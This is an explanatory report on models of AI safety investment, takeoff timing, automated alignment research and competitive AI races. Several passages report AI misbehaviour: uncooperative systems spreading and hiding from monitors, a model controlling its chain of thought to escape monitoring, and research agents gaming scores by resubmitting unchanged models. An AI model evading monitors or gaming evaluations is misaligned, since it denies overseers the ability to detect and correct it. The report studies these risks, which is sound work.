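The assumption that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute limits how much a cut in safety compute can raise the risk. Ending dedicated safety compute would raise a reference risk of 75 percent to 80 percent if nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, and to above 99 percent if all learning needed it. A reference risk of 25 percent would rise to 28 and 68 percent in the same two cases, compared with 43 percent in the table. The assumption therefore matters at least as much as the value of σ, and it is no better supported by evidence.

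The figure of one half is probably too high for the takeoff period, which begins when AI systems fully automate software engineering. By then, AI agents would also do much of the safety research, and they need compute to run. People can learn from models in use by reading transcripts and thinking, but even this work would take compute if AI systems read most of the transcripts, as they already do at Anthropic. Cuts to safety compute would then do more harm than the table suggests.

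Gan's main case also assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value. But a method for reading one model's reasoning might fail on a later model that reasons in a form people cannot follow. Gan tests a case in which the initial knowledge loses half of its protective effect by the end of the takeoff period. The reference risk rises to 87 percent, and a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 77 percent. This still cuts cumulative hazard by 29 percent, compared with 37 percent when knowledge keeps its value.

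Modest spillover from safety research into capability raises the risk only slightly. If each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, the same 14.5 percent share leaves a risk of 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. The result could be quite different if the fraction were much higher. If safety research speeds up capability and is also weak, with results that fade, nearly tripling the safety share lowers the risk only from 98.6 to 98.1 percent.

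The most optimistic assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan follows the AI Futures Project in assuming this, reasoning that a highly capable AI system still under human control could help align its successors. If the final model's state hazard instead continues, declining only as safety knowledge accumulates, a developer with a 14.5 percent safety share faces a 99 percent risk. Scaled to a 25 percent reference, the same case gives about 64 percent. Safety research still lowers cumulative hazard by a large fraction, but the remaining hazard makes catastrophe likely. For readers who expect powerful AI systems to stay dangerous for years, the table is useful for estimating how much a cut adds to the hazard, but not for its levels of risk.

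### When misaligned systems hide

Safety research in Gan's model has no opponent. Misaligned systems make the hazard larger, but they do nothing to undo what researchers have learned. The research group EleutherAI drops that assumption in a second quantitative model, which it summarises in EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*

The model divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. People and cooperative AI systems produce more cooperative labour, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. They build monitoring technology that exposes uncooperative behaviour so that people can fix it. Uncooperative systems produce more of their own kind and get better at evading detection. Monitoring also becomes harder as AI systems grow larger and more complex.

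On the model's central path, with business as usual, about 25 percent of AI labour ends up uncooperative. This is a share of the work AI systems do, whereas Gan's 25 percent is a probability of catastrophe. EleutherAI adds that small changes from the central path lead to a full takeover, and that good outcomes are also consistent with the evidence. It inferred the inputs from public data and describes several of the most important ones as very uncertain.

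Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncooperative AI labour would grow by 30 percent a month if nobody interfered, and that monitoring finds and removes 40 percent a month. The labour then shrinks by 10 percent a month, so 100 units fall to 28 after a year. If a cut in safety investment halves the removal rate to 20 percent, the labour grows by 10 percent a month, and 100 units become 314 after a year. The same cut would do almost no lasting harm if uncooperative systems could not yet reproduce themselves, because there would be little growth for monitoring to hold back.

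In Gan's model, halving safety compute always raises cumulative hazard by the same 22 percent. A model that includes an opponent can have a threshold below which misaligned systems spread faster than people can find them. EleutherAI says that nearly all uncooperative behaviour today comes from leakage, and that uncooperative models cannot yet sustain themselves without human help. If that is right, developers are still on the safer side of any such threshold, and cuts today would appear to do less harm than the same cuts later in an intelligence explosion. The threshold would also be hard to see coming, because observed misbehaviour could fall if models became better at hiding it, just as it would if they behaved better.

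Both models are only structured guesses. Gan's two papers are unreviewed preprints, and EleutherAI published its model on its own blog. In both, the case for safety research also depends on the starting assumption that researchers can discover things that make dangerous systems safer. The models do show which unknowns matter most within them. In Gan's, these are the productivity of research and the share of learning that needs compute. In EleutherAI's, they are the rates at which uncooperative behaviour leaks in and spreads.

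### What a measurement would look like

Gan proposes measuring how fast particular kinds of safety work reduce the hazard that assessors find, and warns against counting publications or evaluation tasks instead. Researchers could start by asking assessors to estimate a developer's risk before and after it adopts a new safety method. These estimates would still be judgments, but it is easier to judge the effect of one method on one set of models than to judge how a whole takeoff period will turn out.

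EleutherAI suggests that developers keep the weights of old models and test them again whenever auditors have better tools. Suppose auditors find 40 problems in a new model, then find 100 in the same weights a year later with better tools. The first audit must have missed at least 60 percent of the problems. If the auditors find only 105 the year after that, with newer tools still, they may be close to finding everything their methods can detect.

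Repeated audits of this kind would show whether safety research is improving detection, and how quickly. They would not measure σ directly, because the problems auditors can find may not be ones that could cause a permanent loss of control. For example, finding sixty more cases of a model cheating on coding tests might matter less than missing one case of a model falsifying safety research.

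## What faster capability growth does to safety work

Faster capability growth while a developer spends its safety budget can either increase or reduce the protection that budget provides. It leaves researchers fewer months for work they have to do in sequence, and their methods stop working on new systems sooner. But it also gives them more capable AI helpers sooner and shortens the time people are exposed to danger at each level of capability.

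### Research that has to happen in sequence

Researchers can do some safety work in parallel. With more staff and chips, a developer can test more ways of catching a deceptive model at the same time. Other work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the step before. Researchers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and they cannot learn whether the repair holds in a larger model until someone has trained that model. Extra chips help little with serial work unless they shorten the individual steps.

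In Gan's equations, spending more compute on safety can make up for a shorter takeoff only up to a point. If the takeoff period lasted nine months instead of 18, a developer would have to learn twice as fast to finish with the same safety knowledge. Because of diminishing returns, that would take 45 percent of its compute, nine times the usual 5 percent. If the period lasted six months, the developer would have to learn three times as fast, but even putting all its compute into safety would speed up learning only 2.74 times. The exact limit depends on Gan's assumed formula, but any formula would have some limit because the safety share can't exceed 100 percent.

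How long the steps take depends on the kind of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run safety experiments that each took about half an hour of training. Five agents tested roughly 150 methods in two days or less, about 30 each, one after another. The researchers warn that harder failures may show up only when a model works on a task for days, and that observing them reliably can take many long runs. If each experiment took three days, 30 in a row would take three months. In Gan's scenario, capability crosses the upper half of its range in those three months.

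Chen and colleagues predict that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback is easier to get on capability work. How much of safety research has to be done in sequence is still a matter of judgment.

### AI systems as safety researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, argues that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There are far more promising ideas than people to test them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten common failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and exploiting loopholes in a task.

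The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model and sent it to a separate evaluator. They shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

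Several rules made cheating harder. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test questions, and a monitoring model read their code before each run. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also hid one test per failure from the agents, to see whether improvements carried over to it.

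In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The leading method improved the hidden test score for all ten failures, and the improvements held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

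The comparison with humans makes the agents look better than they are, because the people each submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the six human methods closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Much of the agents' advantage may come from the number of attempts, although being able to make so many is useful in itself.

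A more serious limit is that every failure in the study already had good tests. Agents that improve a score have no score to improve when a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a test for it. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and they did not study problems where people have to judge whether an answer is right and could miss a flaw. The failures that matter most in an intelligence explosion are likely to be harder to test for than the ones in the study.

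One smaller experiment came closer to the situation developers expect. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is some evidence that a weaker, trusted model could help align its successor. However, the two models are only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the final scores covered the same ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

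Such helpers make up for lost time only if they speed up safety research about as much as capability research. If AI made both ten times faster, each gain in capability would still come with the same amount of safety work. If capability research became ten times faster but safety research only five times faster, each gain would come with half as much safety work. In Gan's main scenario, models make capability research ten times more productive and safety research no more productive. The August results make that look too pessimistic, at least for failures that researchers can measure.

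### Safety methods that stop working

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI had also found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which was reassuring because a model without that control can't easily hide a plan from readers.

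GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model sometimes escaped monitoring when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to do so.

OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, though a model could also receive fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

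Astra also differs from most earlier models because it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that it would lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

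A loss of readable reasoning would also make automated safety research less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent had merely resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. A developer that responds to faster capability growth by using more AI for safety research therefore relies more on this monitoring, which may stop working as models become more capable.

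Faster growth also leaves less time to replace a method that has failed. Gan tests a case where half of safety knowledge fades. Solving the equations for a full-speed takeoff period gives a peak in usable knowledge of about 1.05 near month 16 and a fall to 0.94 by month 18, even though research never stops. In the final weeks, capability rises so quickly that old results lose value faster than researchers can add new ones. Without this loss, usable knowledge would have reached 1.55.

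### When slowing down raises the risk

The best argument for speed is that state hazard builds up every month a dangerous system is in use. Gan proves that if safety research yields little or nothing, a developer raises its total risk by permanently lowering the share of its compute that goes to capability research.

One AI Futures Project proposal reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, capability research falls from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 30 months. If the safety research is worthless, the risk rises from 75 to about 80 percent. Another of the project's proposals, which lets companies use only older models for AI research, raises the risk to about 92 percent because it slows development most towards the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

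An early pause can reduce risk even when researchers learn nothing from it. If the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months, the weak initial model adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Meanwhile the developer's compute quadruples, so it later passes through the dangerous capability levels faster, which avoids 0.201 of cumulative hazard. The risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

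This result assumes that a sudden jump in capability is no more dangerous than the same gain made gradually. If sudden jumps are worse, the rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, since chips left unused during a pause could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

The argument against slowing down therefore depends on safety research being close to useless. Gan also tested the minimum compute shares under ten assumptions about how safety research works and found that they lowered the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. The August study is some evidence that the research is not useless, though correcting flattery in a small model is a much smaller achievement than preventing a permanent loss of control.

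### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard, and a deadline, which keeps development from falling too far behind a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of about 1 percent a month for each company. Gan sets a combined ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or roughly 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, no capability level may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

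Gan then works out whether both promises can hold:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The takeoff period may last 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

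The work fits in the available time, but the margin depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and it would be impossible to keep both promises under any plan. Keeping both requires at least 57 percent of the fitted productivity, and the true minimum is higher because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final system.

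### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's solution, the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows its original development schedule a year late.

As the developer's compute grows, the second stage needs a smaller share of it. After a year, the developer has four times as many chips, so the compute that was once half its total is now an eighth. It can keep the other seven eighths on safety research while capability rises at the original pace.

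The plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At that minimum, safety knowledge grows by 1.96 in the first year and by 2.78 in the next 18 months. These gains divide the final hazard by about 114. This is twice the factor of 57 because the developer must also offset the step hazard of reaching the last level. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at the minimum productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

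The ceiling alone would not guarantee such a low risk. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's risk is much lower because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator that wanted to limit the total risk would have to cap the total as well as the monthly rate.

Customers would receive no service until month 30 and would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure of the fitted productivity, a version with seven and a half months of initial learning would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent and leave a risk of about 8 percent. Gan assumes that the developer's compute keeps doubling every six months, which is hard to believe of a company with no sales for two and a half years, unless a government or very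 patient investors paid for the chips.

The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from the weakest model will still protect people from the strongest. If half of that knowledge no longer applied to the strongest model, learning first would keep the ceiling only if research were more productive than the fitted value. Astra shows that a safety method can lose some of its effectiveness within a single generation of models.

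### Early or late safety work

Gan calculates the value of extra time by comparing what researchers learn in a month with the danger of waiting:

value of a month = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of the takeoff period, an extra month at the usual safety share reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). The benefit shrinks later because there is less hazard left to prevent and holding the current system in place becomes more dangerous. By month 15.9, an extra month no longer helps.

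The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view. It says that a fixed limit on research compute adds time mostly at low capability levels, but that time is "much more valuable" late in an intelligence explosion, when moving too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and with governing AI.

The disagreement is about how much better the late research would be and how long early results last. The table shows how much the choice matters by giving the risk that remains in Gan's scenario with a 12-month pause that moves capability compute into safety. At full speed, the risk in that scenario would be 75 percent. The 24 percent figure is calculated from Gan's formulas.

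| How safety research behaves | Pause at the start | Pause at month nine |
|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, lasting knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Productivity triples, half of knowledge fades | 30% | 27% |

A developer loses 9 percentage points if it waits when it should have started early, and 3 if it starts early when it should have waited. A developer that didn't know which row described its situation would do better to start early, unless it had good reason to think the second row more likely. The case for waiting would be stronger if late AI helpers made safety research much more than three times as productive. The August study makes that conceivable for problems with clear tests.

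Gan's separate case for using more safety compute early, which leaves less for customers, depends on three further conditions. Lost services must count equally whenever customers lose them, the danger must end with the takeoff period, and learning must depend on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. The second condition matters because knowledge gained late can still prevent a great deal of hazard if the final systems stay dangerous for years. Gan notes that some economic models of growth and catastrophe reach the opposite conclusion, because societies in them spend more on safety as they get richer.

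Waiting also carries risks that have nothing to do with AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers when to deploy a superintelligent system if deployment becomes safer each year but something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. In one example, the deployment risk falls by a tenth each year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. If the deployment risk is 5 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and adds about 0.1 points of background risk, so it is better to wait. The reduction and the added risk are equal when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

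That threshold is very different if the harm from waiting is the death of people alive today instead of the extinction of humanity. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year, and a successful superintelligence would save them, the same arithmetic implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once deployment risk falls to roughly 10 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the perspective of existing people and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. After allowing for quality of life and other factors, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

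For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom would move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. This resembles the AI Futures Project's preference for extra time late in development, but Bostrom accepts far more risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls that kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65, so he is objecting on behalf of the same people whose interests Bostrom considers.

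Bostrom had also planned to work out what timing would minimize the risk to humanity, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets that question aside. His results therefore do not show that people who give weight to future generations should favor speed. On their view, a year's delay does much less harm, because people who die during the wait leave descendants, whereas extinction would leave none.

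## How competition cuts safety work and can cancel its benefit

A developer with rivals has a reason to spend less on safety than it would without them. It pays for all its safety research and may lose its lead by doing it, but shares the benefit with everyone a catastrophe would reach. Suppose a set of tests costs one company $100 million and lowers the expected loss from a catastrophe by $60 million at each of three companies. The tests are worth $180 million to the industry, yet no company gains by paying for them alone. The company also leaves the public's losses out of its calculation.

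The delay from safety testing can hurt a developer more than the expense of the tests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the progress a developer gives up for safety testing an "alignment tax". Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure on safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would divert time and resources from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

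### A race between two firms

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the pressure to cut safety work as a simple game in which several firms race to build the first powerful AI system. Each firm has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

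A working system is worth 1 to the firm that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a firm gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. The firms settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

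Take two firms with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, neither of which knows anyone's ability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and its system always works, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one firm lowers its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 56.4 percent and its payoff to 0.564 × 0.9 = 0.508. The other firm has the same reason to cut. With n firms, the cutting stops at

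s = µ/(e × n) = 1.5/(1 × 2) = 0.75

If the formula gives more than 1, both firms take full precautions. When both cut precautions to 0.75, each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.375. If one firm cut further to 0.70, its payoff would be 0.533 × 0.70 = 0.373, so neither goes lower. Both have lost a quarter of their expected payoff without gaining an advantage, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25 percent. If enmity were 0.75 or less, both firms would keep full precautions.

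The table shows the chance of disaster with more firms and with more information, using the same µ and e. The percentages come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Number of firms | Firms know nobody's ability | Each firm knows only its own | Firms know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous here because each firm is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk that matters only if it wins. The effect can reverse when each firm knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. With µ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two firms to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak firms take risks and the best of five firms is rarely weak.

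Information about ability does harm because firms can use it to judge when skipping precautions is worthwhile. A firm that knows it is weak will take more risk. If everyone's ability is public, a leader far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, but one with a close rival has to drop most of them to stay ahead.

Later work questions the result on information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a finding by Emery-Xu and others that revealing capabilities publicly usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The game also lets each firm choose only once, so no firm can respond when it learns that a rival has broken a promise, and it leaves out customers, who might leave a careless firm. Since nobody can measure µ or e for real AI companies, the percentages illustrate the mechanism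 but are little guide to the size of the actual danger.

### Why the newer models disagree

Economists have since modeled races in which danger accumulates over time or firms divide a budget. They disagree about whether greater danger makes firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that firms race as if the risk were absent, however large the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk makes self-interested firms slow down without a government telling them to.

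The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about how much danger a firm can remove by slowing down. If a rival would soon deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, catastrophe is just as likely whether the firm races or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, risk depends on how far the most capable AI system is ahead of safety. A leader that stops can reduce the risk to zero once safety catches up, as long as its rival then stops too.

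Their two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Disaster ends both firms' profits, and λ measures the hazard they face if they race ahead of safety. The outcomes depend on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms at the pace of safety.
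- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing throughout is not.

Over most of the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the race going.

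Secrecy makes pacing harder because if firms see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Because firms in this model can respond to what they see, information about rivals makes the race safer, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

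*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a case between these extremes. Three laboratories develop AI separately and each contributes a third of the hazard, so a laboratory that slows down removes only part of the danger. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning it.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept it. If the three laboratories acted as one, a reduction of 0.0025 would make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires 0.0825: 0.0025 for the delayed profits, 0.005 because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 0.075 because it is competing for the prize. At the pace that would maximise their joint profits, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the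 risk would be 6 percent instead of 75.

Gan chose the contest's strength to make the laboratories race at the speed the AI Futures Project assumed, so its size is an input. The exercise does show that impatience and shared danger alone could not explain such a fast race in this model. Shared danger matters more if the risk is lower. Averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed, Gan finds that the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and coordination when the risk at full speed is 25 percent, down from 65 percent.

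In Gan's model, laboratories always give 5 percent of their compute to safety, so competition makes them faster without shrinking safety's share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms in this model, more of it goes to speed and less to safety.

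Both papers find that adding rivals makes the race riskier, but they model the new rivals differently. Gan gives every new laboratory its own compute. Two laboratories then put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four put in 95 percent and face 81 percent. These figures assume that a new laboratory doesn't add to the industry's hazard at a given research share. If it does, laboratories may each slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates for up to five laboratories.

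Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm values a catastrophe at −100 and the prize for winning at 20. If only its rivals race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. If the firm joins, that chance rises to 32 percent, and the firm has a one in five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. Staying out is worth −30 to the firm, and joining is worth −32 + 0.2 × 0.68 × 20, or about −29.3. The firm therefore joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced. In her university's account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda also explains that firms race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

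When fewer firms are racing than the critical number, giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe, because firms that expect to gain from AGI put some of the extra into safety to protect that gain. Above that number, more resources raise the risk. A subsidy for AI companies could therefore help or harm, depending on how many are racing.

### When one developer holds back

Anthropic has already had to decide whether to hold back even if its competitors don't. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version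 relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors pressed on. The policy also argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most advanced models. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another weakness of the new condition is that the promise to pause no longer applies in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

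The race models support Anthropic's claim that a laboratory loses a lot by stopping alone. In the three-laboratory case, Gan's formulas imply that if one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace and the other two adjust, the slower laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting its own better chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

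In these results, one laboratory stopping alone still reduces the risk. Its rivals slow down too, cutting the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point fall is large, although it is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about one firm's influence. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down, which can leave all the firms better off.

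In Gan's model, when one laboratory shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory owns anyway, and speed up if it is small. The model's main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses. Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a government that restrains its own companies has a similar problem, because a foreign rival can keep advancing.

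Anthropic's best reply is that some developers are more careful than others. Gan gives all three laboratories the same safety methods, so the model leaves out any benefit from having the most careful company in front. Jensen and colleagues address a similar question when they ask which of two competitors a funder should help. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more safety-conscious one is better if the gap between their attitudes is large enough. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the help often makes the outcome less safe because it can intensify the race. On this model, the case for keeping a careful company at the frontier requires evidence that it is much more careful than its rivals, and a pledge that weakens under competition is some evidence against that.

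### When firms respond to safer technology by racing faster

AI developers with better safety methods may move faster, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Gan tests this by assuming safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If laboratories kept using 50 percent of their compute for capability research, the risk of losing control would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead they raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the increase in capability research cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

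A larger safety budget has a similar result. If a regulator doubled every laboratory's safety share to 10 percent, the risk would fall to about 65 percent if the laboratories kept working at their original speed. Gan finds that they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 67.5 percent. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Safety research still lowers the risk in all these cases.

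The response can be much worse if firms are also free to drop their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a system built without precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose instead that better technology lowers this chance to q, so that a firm with precautions s causes a disaster with probability q × (1 − s). Their paper does not consider this case, but repeating their calculation gives

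risk = 1 − q × µ/(e × n)

as long as firms still take some precautions. As q falls, the risk rises. In the two-firm example, the risk begins at 25 percent. Lowering q to 0.8 leads both firms to reduce their precautions from 0.75 to 0.5, and the risk goes up to 40 percent. At a q of about 0.57, they take no precautions at all and the risk is 57 percent. From then on they have nothing left to cut and further progress does lower the risk, but it gets back below 25 percent only when q is below 0.25.

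The risk rises because safer technology reduces the penalty for cutting a precaution but not the lead a firm gains by cutting it. This outweighs the direct benefit only if firms still have precautions to give up and giving them up still wins them a useful lead. The laboratories in Gan's model cannot reduce their safety share, and diminishing returns limit how much speed they can gain, so they lose only part of the safety benefit. A rule that sets minimum precautions would bring real developers closer to the situation in Gan's model. Customers who refuse unreliable products might have some of the same effect, though they have little reason to check for dangers that arise inside the company.

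What the safety research achieves also matters, as an example with Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs shows. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms can keep to the pace of safety and face no risk. If research makes running ahead less dangerous and lowers the hazard to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms race instead, the chance of disaster over five units of time is 86 percent. Fudenberg and Koh do not conclude that making it less dangerous to run ahead can increase the risk of disaster, but this follows from their result that a higher hazard favours pacing.

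Research that makes safety advance faster has the opposite effect in the model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At the same hazard of 0.4, pacing is then an equilibrium and racing throughout is not, because a firm gains little by running ahead when safety is about to catch up. This gives funders a good reason to prefer research that makes more capable systems safe to build over research that only makes a reckless race more survivable, when they can tell the two apart.

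Cheaper compute can also raise the risk while every firm spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues write the odds that a firm avoids a disaster as

odds = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Performance is proportional to the compute spent on it raised to the power β, and A is a constant. Here α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and are unrelated to the profit rates above. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at one half and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent. To keep the odds constant while doubling its performance compute, the firm would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8.

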